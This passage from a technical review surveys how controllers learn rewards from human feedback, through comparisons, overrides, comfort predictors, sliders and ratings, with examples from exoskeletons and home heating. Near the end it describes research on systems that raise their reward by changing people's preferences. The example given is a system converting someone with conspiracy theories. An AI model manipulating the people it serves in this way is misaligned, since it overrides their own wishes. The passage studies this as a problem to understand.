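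Wearers can also search for the settings they prefer themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people who had never used an exoskeleton adjusted four timings with a remote control until they were satisfied. Each adjustment let them compare the new feel with the old one, although they never formally chose between two options. They tried a median of 30.5 settings and took 10.9 minutes on average. With their preferred setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when the motors gave no assistance.

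On average, they felt less in control of their walking with assistance, and their mean score on a questionnaire about this fell from 0.80 to 0.49 on a scale of 0 to 1. Schäfer and colleagues did not give the questionnaire for an untuned profile, so the drop may come from being pushed at all rather than from the tuning.

Precise tuning did not measurably save energy either. Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but moving any one of them by up to 8% did not significantly change energy use. The participants may have been tuning for comfort, which the researchers did not measure. They also searched unsystematically, changing one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases and sometimes trying only one direction. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend letting an algorithm guide the search, much as Liu and colleagues do.

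### Steering a room while it is still warming up

A wearer can judge a new exoskeleton setting within seconds, but a room takes much longer to respond to a change in heating. Most methods that learn from comparisons treat each setting as if its effect were immediate. Wang and colleagues designed a controller that can learn while the temperature is still changing.

At each step, the controller adds a small random nudge to the heating and asks whether the occupant is more comfortable than at the previous step. It then updates its setting u:

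u ← u + (η / 2δ) · b · v

Here v is the direction of the nudge, δ is its size, η controls how far the setting moves, and b is +1 for "better" and −1 for "worse". If the setting is 20, η = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and the nudge is upwards, the controller tries 20.5. "Better" then moves the setting to 20.1, and "worse" moves it to 19.9. The next nudge is again in a random direction. One answer is weak evidence about the right direction, but over many steps the setting tends to drift towards values that cause less discomfort. The setting moves by the same amount whether the occupant felt a slight improvement or a huge one.

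Wang and colleagues proved that the system stays stable and that the setting ends up, on average, near the best one. The proof assumes that the building settles by itself under constant heating, that discomfort forms a single bowl-shaped curve around the best setting, and that the occupant's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The remaining error depends on the size of the nudges and on how quickly the building settles. In a slow building, the occupant may feel better because of heat added several steps ago, while the controller attributes the improvement to the latest nudge. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of two systems, the slower one overshot its target further and fluctuated more.

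In another test, the controller ran on a simulated building, with a standard comfort formula in place of an occupant. After careful tuning of η and δ, it tracked the best temperature without much overshoot. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the comfort formula lacks the bowl shape that the proof requires. A real occupant would also have to answer at every step, 96 times a day in the flat.

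### Getting more from each choice

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits. Singling out one of Ramella and colleagues' 40 profiles takes at least six choices, even if the wearer never makes a mistake and each choice halves the remaining profiles.

Most questions reveal far less than one bit, so it matters which pair comes next. Merker and colleagues choose the pair with the highest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty about the person's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already had the person's true preferences. Suppose the occupant cares mainly about either warmth or the bill, and both are equally likely:

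| Pair of evenings | Chance of choosing the first if warmth matters | Chance if the bill matters | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and expensive, or cool and cheap | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Two almost identical evenings | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Warm and cheap, or cool and expensive | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The best overall prediction for both pairs is 50%. An algorithm that chose pairs only by how uncertain the prediction was would rank them equally, and might keep asking about near-identical evenings. Information gain is higher for the first pair, which is also easy for the occupant to judge.

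Merker and colleagues apply this to robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may avoid the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. Their method treats the neglected aspect as unknown, which steers the questions towards it. In simulation, the method recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% more after ten.

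The researchers also tried telling people which aspect to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, both the better questions and the explanations improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had given the participants their goals, so the study did not test how well the method captures people's own wishes.

Explanations can also narrow people's answers too much. In simulations with one neglected aspect, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined. If someone considers only the distance between the cup and the person, their answer doesn't show how much that distance matters compared with the laptop. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the aspect the robot had asked about.

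Some pairs will still be nearly equal, and a forced choice between them is mostly noise. Liu and colleagues let wearers report no preference and counted this as one vote for each option. They explain that this leaves the average estimate unchanged but reduces the uncertainty, so the algorithm usually moves on to a different pair. This again treats unsure wearers as if they were indifferent. A skip button would avoid that but waste the comparison.

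Comparisons can take considerable time, because each answer requires two behaviours. In Ramella and colleagues' study, participants walked for 20 seconds with one profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other to give one answer. Wang and colleagues need only one new behaviour per answer, because the person compares it with the previous step. This relies on the person remembering how the previous step felt, and Ramella and colleagues kept their trials short partly because people forget.

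### Which moment decided the choice

An occupant who prefers Monday evening to Tuesday evening may be thinking of a single cold half-hour on Tuesday. The label covers the whole evening, so the system has to work out which moments influenced the choice, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't help, because it uses only the total reward for each segment. A reward of 5 at one moment and a reward of 0.1 at each of 50 moments give the same total, so they fit the choice equally well.

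In practice, reward models tend to predict nearly flat rewards across a segment. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard model predicted almost the same reward throughout a clip of a robot arm closing a box, although the true reward varied widely. They explain that training stops widening the gap between the two segments' total rewards once the preferred segment is ahead. Strictly, this effect weakens rather than stops, as the slope of the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.5 when the totals are equal to about 0.02 when the preferred segment leads by 4.

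Their remedy is to give more weight to moments that resemble an expert demonstration. For each moment t in a segment, the algorithm finds the most similar moment in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The weight is

w_t = exp(−d_t / τ) / Σ exp(−d / τ)

where the sum runs over all moments in the segment and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.7, the value that worked best, three moments at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 get weights of 74%, 21% and 5%. The reward model then uses the weighted total in the Bradley-Terry formula.

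With one demonstration and 200 simulated choices, Gao and colleagues' method closed the box 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the standard model and 18% for copying the demonstration without any choices. Gao and colleagues also collected 200 choices from experienced human annotators for each of two tasks. With these choices, their method succeeded 56% of the time on the box and 70% on a sweeping task, compared with 19% and 39% for a method meant to learn the important moments from choices alone.

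The method needs a demonstration, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. It may also give little weight to the moment that caused a rejection. If an annotator rejected a clip because the arm dropped the lid, that moment will probably look unlike anything in the demonstration.

### When people disagree with the answer key

Most of the robot-arm results above come from simulated teachers. These usually calculate the true return of each of the two segments, using a formula the benchmark's designers wrote, and pick the segment with the higher return. People do not always agree with that formula.

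Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to judge clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with 400 comparisons for each training run. They show one pair of clips with different true returns and report that, in comparisons like it, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. A movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to someone watching it. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this disagreement occurred. The interface displayed each clip's return above it as a guide for difficult cases, so the volunteers could see that the clip they preferred had the lower return. Without that information, they might have chosen the lower-return clip more often.

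Researchers test their methods with imperfect simulated teachers, but these make a different kind of mistake. Cao and colleagues used one that chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it erred mostly on close pairs, and another that gave the wrong answer to a random 10% or 15% of questions, however obvious. On the button-pressing task, learning from comparisons alone succeeded 71.8% of the time with the first teacher. With the second teacher and a different learning method, success fell to 16.0% at a 10% error rate and 2.3% at 15%. Adding a hand-written starting formula raised these three success rates to 98.5%, 98.8% and 46.0%, respectively.

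A volunteer who likes graceful movement can choose consistently, but according to a different reward from the designers'. A reward model could learn these preferences. Flipping labels at random simulates only random errors, so it cannot show how a method would cope with this volunteer. Tests with simulated teachers are useful for comparing how quickly algorithms recover a known reward, but the number of answers they need may be a poor guide to the number needed from real people.

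The disagreement also makes it harder to judge the finished controller. If the volunteers prefer smooth movements, a controller that has learned this preference may get a lower true return than one that ignored it. Cao and colleagues scored their human test by how often the arm opened the window. Their method learned faster than PEBBLE by that measure, but the success rate does not measure whether the arm moved the way the volunteers liked. Liu and colleagues checked this more directly in their exoskeleton study by having the people who made the comparisons try the result and choose between it and the alternatives.

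## The case for giving the controller preferences as state

In Liu and colleagues' exoskeleton study, wearers had to start a new set of comparisons at each walking speed, because the best settings for a slow walk might not suit a fast one. Heating has the same problem. The occupant of a flat may want 19°C after a run and 22°C when they have a cold, and learning a separate reward for each case would require new answers and training.

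Another approach treats the preference as something to observe, like the outdoor temperature. The controller trains in advance on many possible preferences, then adapts immediately to the current one when in use. The state expands from the physical situation s to the pair (s, z), where z is a preference variable. The controller becomes π(a | s, z) and the reward becomes r(s, a, z).

As with button presses, z helps only if the reward depends on it too, unless z also provides other useful information, as when a recent button press shows that someone is home. Suppose two people use the flat at different times, equally often. One likes 19°C and the other 22°C, and discomfort is the square of the distance from the preferred temperature. If the reward always aims for 20.5°C, the controller will hold 20.5°C even when the state identifies who is home, and each person's discomfort will be 1.5² = 2.25.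 If the reward depends on the person but the state doesn't identify them, 20.5°C is still the best choice on average. If both the state and the reward include z, the controller holds 19°C for one person and 22°C for the other, and discomfort falls to zero.

The preference variable usually takes one of three forms:

| Form of z | What the person provides | When it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
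| Recent overrides | A press when uncomfortable | At the next step | Silence is ambiguous |
| Predicted probability of comfort | Past votes and current sensor readings | Whenever the readings change | The predictor may be wrong |
| Learned code | A few comparisons or labels | When the person answers more questions | A few answers may give the wrong code |

### Overrides that act at once and stay on record

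In the heating and cooling system that Liang and colleagues simulated, an override replaces the controller's choice within the same 15-minute step, so a cold occupant gets heat even if the controller has learned nothing. From the next step, the override also appears in the controller's four-hour record.

The discomfort cost gives an override from i steps ago a weight of e − e^(i/16), which is 1.65 for the previous step, 1.07 for two hours ago and 0 for four hours ago. As the formula is written, the sum covers only earlier overrides, so the first override after four quiet hours adds no discomfort cost, and the controller loses only the small bonus for a quiet step. The term therefore mainly discourages the controller from causing repeated overrides.

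Liang and colleagues also tested a version that had no information about whether anyone was home. The record partly filled this gap, since only people at home press buttons. But when nobody pressed a button, the occupant could have been comfortable, out, or not bothering to respond. In the test with a less responsive occupant, the average temperature error in this version varied by up to about 12%, compared with less than 0.5% when the controller had exact information about when people would be home.

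### A comfort predictor for each person

Between presses, a predictor can estimate how someone feels. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) builds one for each of 14 people in a public dataset, who wore sensors in daily life and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. Each predictor uses heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature near the body, and recent weather. It returns a probability for each answer, such as 10% for "cooler", 60% for "no change" and 30% for "warmer".

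The researchers split each person's data in time order. They trained three kinds of model that combine many decision trees on the first 70% and used the next 10% to pick the best. They then retrained that model on both parts and tested it on the last 20%, so the test measured how well it predicted under later conditions rather than how well it filled gaps between known ones.

With eight hours of weather data, the predictors were right 71.5% of the time on average, ranging from 39% for one participant to 89% for another. But the participant with 89% had a Cohen's kappa of zero, which means the predictor agreed with their answers no more than chance would. Always predicting the most common answer would have been equally accurate.

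The probabilities enter the controller's state, along with the sensor readings and the previous action. The controller can then cool or warm the surroundings by up to five degrees, or leave them alone. Its reward is

R = w_c · p − w_a · |a| − w_s · (1 if the action changed) − w_e · E

where p is the predicted probability, after the action, that the person wants no further change. The other terms penalise large adjustments, frequent switching and estimated energy use E.

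Suppose w_c is 1, w_a is 0.02 and w_s is 0.05, energy is free, and the controller did nothing at the last step. If warming by two degrees would raise p from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward is 0.7 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.61, which beats the 0.5 for doing nothing. If warming would raise p only to 0.55, the reward is 0.46, so the controller does better to wait.

Ihianle and colleagues compared three learning controllers. A contextual bandit picks the action with the highest immediate reward, Q-learning also counts future rewards, and a deep Q-network is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. With one hour of weather data, the results were:

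| Controller | Predicted comfort | Steps with no change | Agreement with people's votes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | 70.0% | 82% | 62% | 0.04 |
| Q-learning | 66.8% | 98% | 69% | −0.01 |
| Deep Q-network | 67.8% | 39% | 44% | 0.13 |

Q-learning matched people's votes most often because most votes were for "no change" and it almost always chose that. Its predicted comfort is therefore roughly what doing nothing would achieve, and the bandit improved on it by only 3.2 percentage points. The deep Q-network was better at detecting when people wanted a change, but it also made many adjustments that nobody asked for.

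The researchers also tried comfort, balanced and energy-saving weightings of the reward, but only for the bandit. Predicted comfort was 70.0%, 69.8% and 69.5%, respectively, while the share of steps with an adjustment was 18%, 16% and 14.5%. Saving energy therefore reduced predicted comfort only slightly.

Ihianle and colleagues rank Q-learning first for comfort per degree of adjustment, but this ratio is hard to interpret because it uses an average adjustment of 2.6 degrees. A controller that acts in about 2% of steps, by at most five degrees each time, can average at most about 0.1 degrees over all steps.

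The controller was tested only in a simulated loop, so no room was heated and no participant felt a change. The dataset has no indoor temperatures, thermostat settings or power use. To simulate warming someone, a program changed the temperature reading and used the same predictor to estimate whether the person would now be comfortable.

### What a probability adds to a label

Suppose the predictor gives these probabilities on two evenings:

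| Evening | Cooler | No change | Warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Tuesday | 2% | 8% | 90% |

The most likely answer is "warmer" on both evenings, so a controller that receives only this label must treat them alike if everything else is equal. Suppose that warming the flat is worth +1 if the occupant wants it, −1 if they are already comfortable and −2 if they want to be cooler. The expected value is 0.55 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.05 on Monday and 0.90 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.78 on Tuesday. If heating carries a penalty of 0.2, it is worth heating on Tuesday but not on Monday. The controller can learn this difference if its state includes the probabilities. It can also respond to a trend, such as the probability of "warmer" rising from 30% to 50% over an hour, before the label changes.

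As with the brain-signal decoder, the probability doesn't show how strong the preference is. Someone who is almost certainly a little cool may have a 10% chance of wanting no change, while someone who is either fine or freezing may have a 40% chance. Ihianle and colleagues' reward would be higher for the second person, even though that person could be much less comfortable.

The predictor's probabilities also need to be calibrated. If the occupant wants more heat on only 60% of the evenings when the predictor gives "warmer" a 90% chance, the controller will heat too readily. Ihianle and colleagues measured how often the predicted labels were right, which doesn't test this kind of inferred confidence.

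### Codes for individuals and groups

A personal predictor needs many votes from each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) pools data from many people and describes each person with a short list of numbers, the code z. A neural network called the encoder estimates a person's code, and how uncertain that estimate is, from a few of their comparisons. A reward model then predicts r(s, z). The researchers train the two networks together with the Bradley-Terry formula, then train a single controller on many codes. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z and the controller adapts without retraining.

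They tested this with simulated users and robots. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, an ordinary reward model averaged their wishes and sent the robot to the wrong place. With codes, the robot usually reached the right place. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues found that their model learned rewards on very different scales for different codes, which made it harder to train one controller for everyone. So they replaced each state's reward with the average predicted probability that the user would prefer that state to others. This puts every user's rewards between 0 and 1, but doesn't show whether one user cares more than another.

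A code based on a few answers may be wrong. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model designed to rely on the code more when the preference signal is strong and less when it is uncertain.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, prefer sorting people into a few groups. They argue that individual codes become unstable when each person gives few labels. They also point out that fully individual controllers are hard to validate. US rules for medical powered leg exoskeletons, for example, require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

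The method starts with good-or-bad labels from many users, each of whom judges a different set of movements. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels and retraining each group's model on its members' labels. The retraining also gives everyone else's labels a small weight, so that a small group's model doesn't overfit. Suppose one group's model gives a user's three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another's gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so if the groups were equally likely beforehand, the user has an 81% probability of belonging to the first.

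Each group gets its own controller, which amounts to putting a group number in the state. Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots. The 30 users were programs that scored movements by giving different weights to three qualities, such as posture and energy efficiency. Each gave 50 or 100 labels. Without label errors, dividing users into three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction than a single shared controller, separate controllers for everyone, or the researchers' adaptation of Poddar and colleagues' method. The least satisfied 30% of users also did better. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

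These results favour group models when labels are scarce. With plenty of labels, individual models may do as well, since they can represent differences within a group. Assigning someone to a fixed group also can't account for preferences that change from hour to hour.

### Sharing answers between conditions

One person's preferences under different conditions may also be related. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) use a Gaussian process to estimate how much a wearer would like each setting under each condition, such as a walking speed. Liu and colleagues' preference-based Bayesian optimisation also uses a Gaussian process, but in Baek, Park and Kim's method, a wearer's answer affects the estimates for similar conditions as well as similar settings.

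For the same exoskeleton setting under two conditions, the model assumes a correlation of

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the conditions and ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades. In the researchers' simulations, the full range of each condition counted as 1 and ℓ was 0.5. Two speeds half the range apart would therefore have a correlation of 0.61, and speeds at opposite ends 0.14.

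Baek and colleagues first tested this on simulated wearers whose preferences changed smoothly between conditions. Each wearer tried five settings per condition. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.611 with the true preferences. Learning each condition separately gave 0.441, and pooling all the answers while ignoring the conditions gave 0.567.

When the conditions were unrelated, sharing lowered the correlation by 0.123 compared with separate learning, averaged over different amounts of feedback. When the preferences were an equal mix of smooth and unrelated components, sharing made no difference. A designer would therefore need some evidence that preferences change smoothly before relying on this method.

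Data from nine healthy adults provide some evidence for sharing preference data across conditions. Six wore an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, and six, including three of the same people, wore an elbow exoskeleton while lifting weights. After trying each setting, they rated it as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and compared it with the previous one. Their preferences were generally more alike under similar conditions. With five settings per condition, sharing data gave correlations of 0.720 for the ankle and 0.526 for the elbow, compared with 0.644 and 0.476 for learning each condition separately. To match the results from sharing, separate learning would have needed about eight settings per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow.

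These people's true preferences are unknown, so the researchers compared the estimates with models fitted to all of each person's answers. Sharing's advantage over separate learning shrank with more feedback, and for the elbow it had reversed by 20 settings per condition. Sharing still predicted held-out answers better. All the human results come from recorded data, so nobody has yet worn a device with settings chosen by this method.

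### When the preference variable is wrong

A controller that relies on z will make mistakes whenever z is wrong. Ihianle and colleagues conclude that the choice of controller matters much more than the choice of weather data for the predictor, but the predictors they compared were about equally accurate, so the result doesn't show what happens with a poor one. Many of the errors also wouldn't show up in the reward. If the predictor rates a cold person as comfortable, the controller leaves them cold and still earns a high reward. People's recorded votes are the only independent check, and all three controllers agreed with them little better than chance.

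Training can make this worse because it favors actions that the predictor rates highly, including those it overrates. Suppose all 11 possible adjustments would leave someone with the same 65% chance of wanting no change, and the predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 11 estimates will average about 73%, so the controller will appear to improve comfort by about eight points even though its choice makes no difference. This effect could explain the bandit's 3.2-point advantage. The predicted-comfort figures cannot rule it out because the same predictor guided and scored the controllers.

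A preference can also go out of date. Liang and colleagues' record drops an override after four hours, so a guest's presses soon stop affecting the heating, but so do the presses of an occupant who is always cold. A code stays the same until someone updates it. Baek and colleagues suspect that feeling a strong push at the wrong moment made some wearers like strong pushes less afterwards, which would make their earlier answers misleading. They suggest giving older answers less weight.

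A controller that adapts to people also reveals information about them. In a simulated home, *adaPARL* found that someone who saw only the thermostat's target temperatures could group them by the occupant's activity with 86% accuracy, which could reveal when the occupant slept or went out. Penalising the controller for actions that revealed too much cut this accuracy to 50%, but also reduced comfort.

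A deeper difficulty is that the controller may influence the preference it observes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward that depends on a person's changing state of mind. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first, which gives a reward of −100, but it changes his mind, and each later one gives +100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, a system that looks more than two steps ahead will always choose to convert him. A heating controller could similarly increase its reward by gradually getting an occupant used to a cooler flat.

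Judging everything by the person's initial preferences removes that incentive but can lock those preferences in, even if the person would later have good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

Adding the preference to the state doesn't settle which preference should count. Suppose the occupant asks in January for a cooler flat to save money, then presses "too cold" in February. The state can include both, but whoever designs the reward must decide which one the controller should follow.

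## The case for asking how much better

Two occupants may both say that Monday evening was better than Tuesday evening, though one found Tuesday a little stuffy and the other found it miserable. The controller gets the same label from both, although only the second would gladly have paid for more heating. Supporters of richer feedback argue that people often know how much better one behaviour was and can say so with little extra effort, because they have already watched the behaviour or sat through it. A slider with 21 positions can carry up to 4.4 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two behaviours.

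People can compare two behaviours with a slider, rate one behaviour at a time, or give a single score to a whole episode, such as a night's heating. Each kind of answer needs its own rule for turning it into reward.

### A slider between two behaviours

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) show the user the usual pair of behaviours, but the user sets a slider instead of choosing one. The slider's position ψ ranges from −1 (a strong preference for the second behaviour) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for the first). They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the system only has to find the weights.

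In the flat, the two features could be comfort and savings on the bill, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights w_c and w_s that add up to 1. Monday was warm and expensive (comfort 1, savings 0), and Tuesday was cold and cheap (comfort 0, savings 1). Monday's reward minus Tuesday's is therefore w_c − w_s. If the occupant picks Monday and makes no mistakes, the system learns that w_c is at least 0.5, which leaves half of the possible weights.

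A slider position of 0.4 is more precise, but the system needs to know what the end of the slider stands for. Wilde and colleagues relate it to δ, the largest difference in reward between any two behaviours, and to a saturation parameter α between 0 and 1. The person pushes the slider to the end once the difference reaches αδ. For smaller differences,

ψ = (difference in reward) / (αδ)

The best possible evening is warm and cheap, with a reward of 1, and the worst is cold and expensive, with a reward of 0, so δ = 1. If α is also 1, a slider position of 0.4 means that w_c − w_s = 0.4, so w_c = 0.7 and w_s = 0.3. One answer is enough to determine both weights here. With three weights, one answer would narrow the possibilities from a triangle to a line across it, and with more weights, to a similarly thin slice.

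People differ in α. Someone who reaches the end of the slider at half the largest difference has α = 0.5, so their answer of 0.4 means a difference of only 0.2 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A second question can distinguish them from someone with α = 1 who also answered 0.4. If both compare Monday with a cold, expensive evening, the difference in reward is w_c. The person with α = 1 puts the slider at 0.7, while the person with α = 0.5 pushes it to the end, because their w_c of 0.6 is more than 0.5. An answer at the end gives only a minimum difference, but that still narrows the weights more than a choice does. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst-case error with sliders is never larger than with choices on the same questions.

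Real answers are noisy, so the method adds a bell-shaped error to the slider position, which widens the thin slice into a band. The system tracks the probability of each combination of weights and α.

The researchers first tested this on a simulated driving task with ten features, using 71 sets of preferences and four values of α. In the comparison method, simulated users could choose either behaviour or answer "about equal". After 20 questions selected for how much information they were expected to provide, the match between learned and true weights (1 is perfect) was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with sliders. The paper's appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90. Driving performance had less room to improve, since it already reached about 97% of the best possible reward with choices and reached all of it with sliders.

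Two user studies followed, in which people watched videos of a robot arm serving a drink and answered ten questions with each method. The first study picked questions at random, and the second picked informative ones. (The first also tried sliders with informative questions, which the table leaves out of the first two rows.)

| Measure | Slider, 18 people | Choice, 18 people | Slider, 14 people | Choice, 14 people |
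|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of ten further slider answers (closer to 0 is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences" (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Slider answers predicted people's further answers significantly better than choices did. The advantage remained when the researchers mixed some choices into those further answers, so it wasn't only because both sets of answers came from sliders. But people were not significantly happier with the robot's final behaviour after using sliders, they found choices easier, and they didn't find sliders more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good path in this simple task, and that better predictions would matter more in a harder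 one.

The predictions were also weak in absolute terms. If the scores use natural logarithms, giving each of the slider's 21 positions equal probability would score about −30. Slider feedback with informative questions barely beat that, and choice feedback did much worse, which suggests the system was confidently wrong about where people would put the slider. The researchers suspect their noise model is inaccurate, because pilot tests gave it a large error of 0.35 on a slider that runs from −1 to 1.

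### Rating one behaviour at a time

Sliders still can't express that one segment is better than another but both are bad. White, Wu and colleagues therefore show people one segment at a time and ask them to rate it as, for example, "bad", "OK" or "good" (*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

The reward model predicts a return for each rated segment, and the method rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide that range into n classes. For a segment with rescaled return R, the probability that the person chooses class i is

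Q(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. A larger k concentrates more of the probability on that class. The loss for each segment is −log Q of the class the person chose.

With three classes, boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7, and k = 30, an evening with a rescaled return of 0.5 has an 11% chance of being rated "bad", 87% "OK" and 2% "good". If the occupant says "OK", the loss is 0.14. If the occupant says "good", the loss is 3.74, and training raises the predicted return.

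The method sets the boundaries according to how often the person uses each rating. If an occupant rates ten evenings and calls four "bad", the method sorts the evenings from lowest to highest predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the fourth and the fifth. For a stricter occupant who calls seven "bad", the boundary goes between the seventh and the eighth. The method can therefore learn from both occupants without knowing in advance what either means by "bad".

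More rating classes carry more information, but only if people can tell them apart. In a study by White and colleagues, one of the researchers taught a simulated running robot using between two and eight classes, with three attempts at each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers explain that raters become inconsistent when there are too many classes to give each one a clear meaning. One rater and three attempts are weak evidence for a precise limit. Tests with simulated teachers, which make no such errors, gave mixed results. On one walking task, five or six classes worked better than comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes worked better than comparisons, and adding more made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the evenly spaced class boundaries they gave the simulated teacher did not suit the four-legged robot.

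Twenty people without experience of these tasks also spent half an hour giving ratings and half an hour giving comparisons. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging. They liked the two methods equally. On the two tasks with a measurable score, the controllers trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

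The ratings in this study had only two classes, so participants could say whether a clip was good or bad, but not how good. The study supports judging one clip at a time, but it doesn't test whether people can grade quality quickly. Participants made more ratings than comparisons per minute, but each comparison covered two clips, so they judged about 17 clips a minute with comparisons and 14 with ratings.

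### Learning from the order of the ratings

As a side effect, White and colleagues' loss pulls the predicted return of every segment in a class towards the middle of that class's range. If an occupant calls two evenings "good", the loss trains the model to predict similar returns for both, even if one was much better.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this with a method called R4, which uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it takes one behaviour from each class, ranks them by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings:

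L = (1/n) Σ (rank − rating)²

Suppose three evenings are rated 0 for "bad", 1 for "OK" and 2 for "good", and the model predicts returns of 3, 1 and 5. The predicted ranks are then 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The loss falls to 0 once the model predicts a higher return for the "OK" evening than for the "bad" one. Ordinary ranks change only when two returns cross, so until then they provide no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which take values in between and change gradually with the returns.

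The method has no boundaries to set, and two "good" evenings can have quite different returns. People can also add or merge classes as they go. For example, an occupant who has rated the worst evening so far 0 can rate an even worse one −1.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated behaviour a higher return than every lower-rated one. Their loss therefore never excludes the person's true reward, whereas White and colleagues' loss can. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes, that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward and that the ranking is exact, though a second version allows small ranking errors. Kharyal and colleagues also show that when ratings contain mistakes, the loss fits the average rating a behaviour would get, so the order is still correct if better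 behaviour gets higher ratings on average.

They then compared R4 on six simulated robot tasks with White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds its own labels to unjudged pairs; and QPA, which draws its questions mainly from the controller's recent behaviour. Every method got the same number of answers. R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and ended with significantly higher returns on four. On a walking task it reached a return of 737, against 627 for the best comparison-based method. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, it reached 537, while none of the others got above about 30.

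Counting answers favors comparisons in one way, since a person would have to watch two segments for each comparison. But all the feedback in these tests was simulated, and the simulated ratings were unusually good. On four of the six tasks, the program sorted the first 40 segments into 16 or 17 classes without a mistake. One such rating can carry about four bits of information, compared with one bit for a comparison. White and colleagues' human rater struggled with just eight classes.

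Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, who judged recorded clips of a reaching arm, a hopping robot or both. Participants chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips that had similar returns under the benchmark's formula, and some used a class only once. With 100 ratings per person, R4 clearly beat White and colleagues' method on both tasks, with an average return of 1,410 against 724 on the hopping task. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study didn't include comparisons, so the evidence for R4's advantage over them comes only from simulated feedback.

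### One score for the whole episode

Some faults in a night's heating, such as a temperature that keeps swinging up and down, don't show up in any single quarter-hour. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one score for each episode, from 0 to K − 1.

Their algorithm describes each episode by a list of features φ and learns a separate set of weights wᵢ for every possible score. The probability of score i is

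P(i) = exp(wᵢ · φ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ)

The value of an episode is its average score, Σ i P(i). If a night has probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, its value is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

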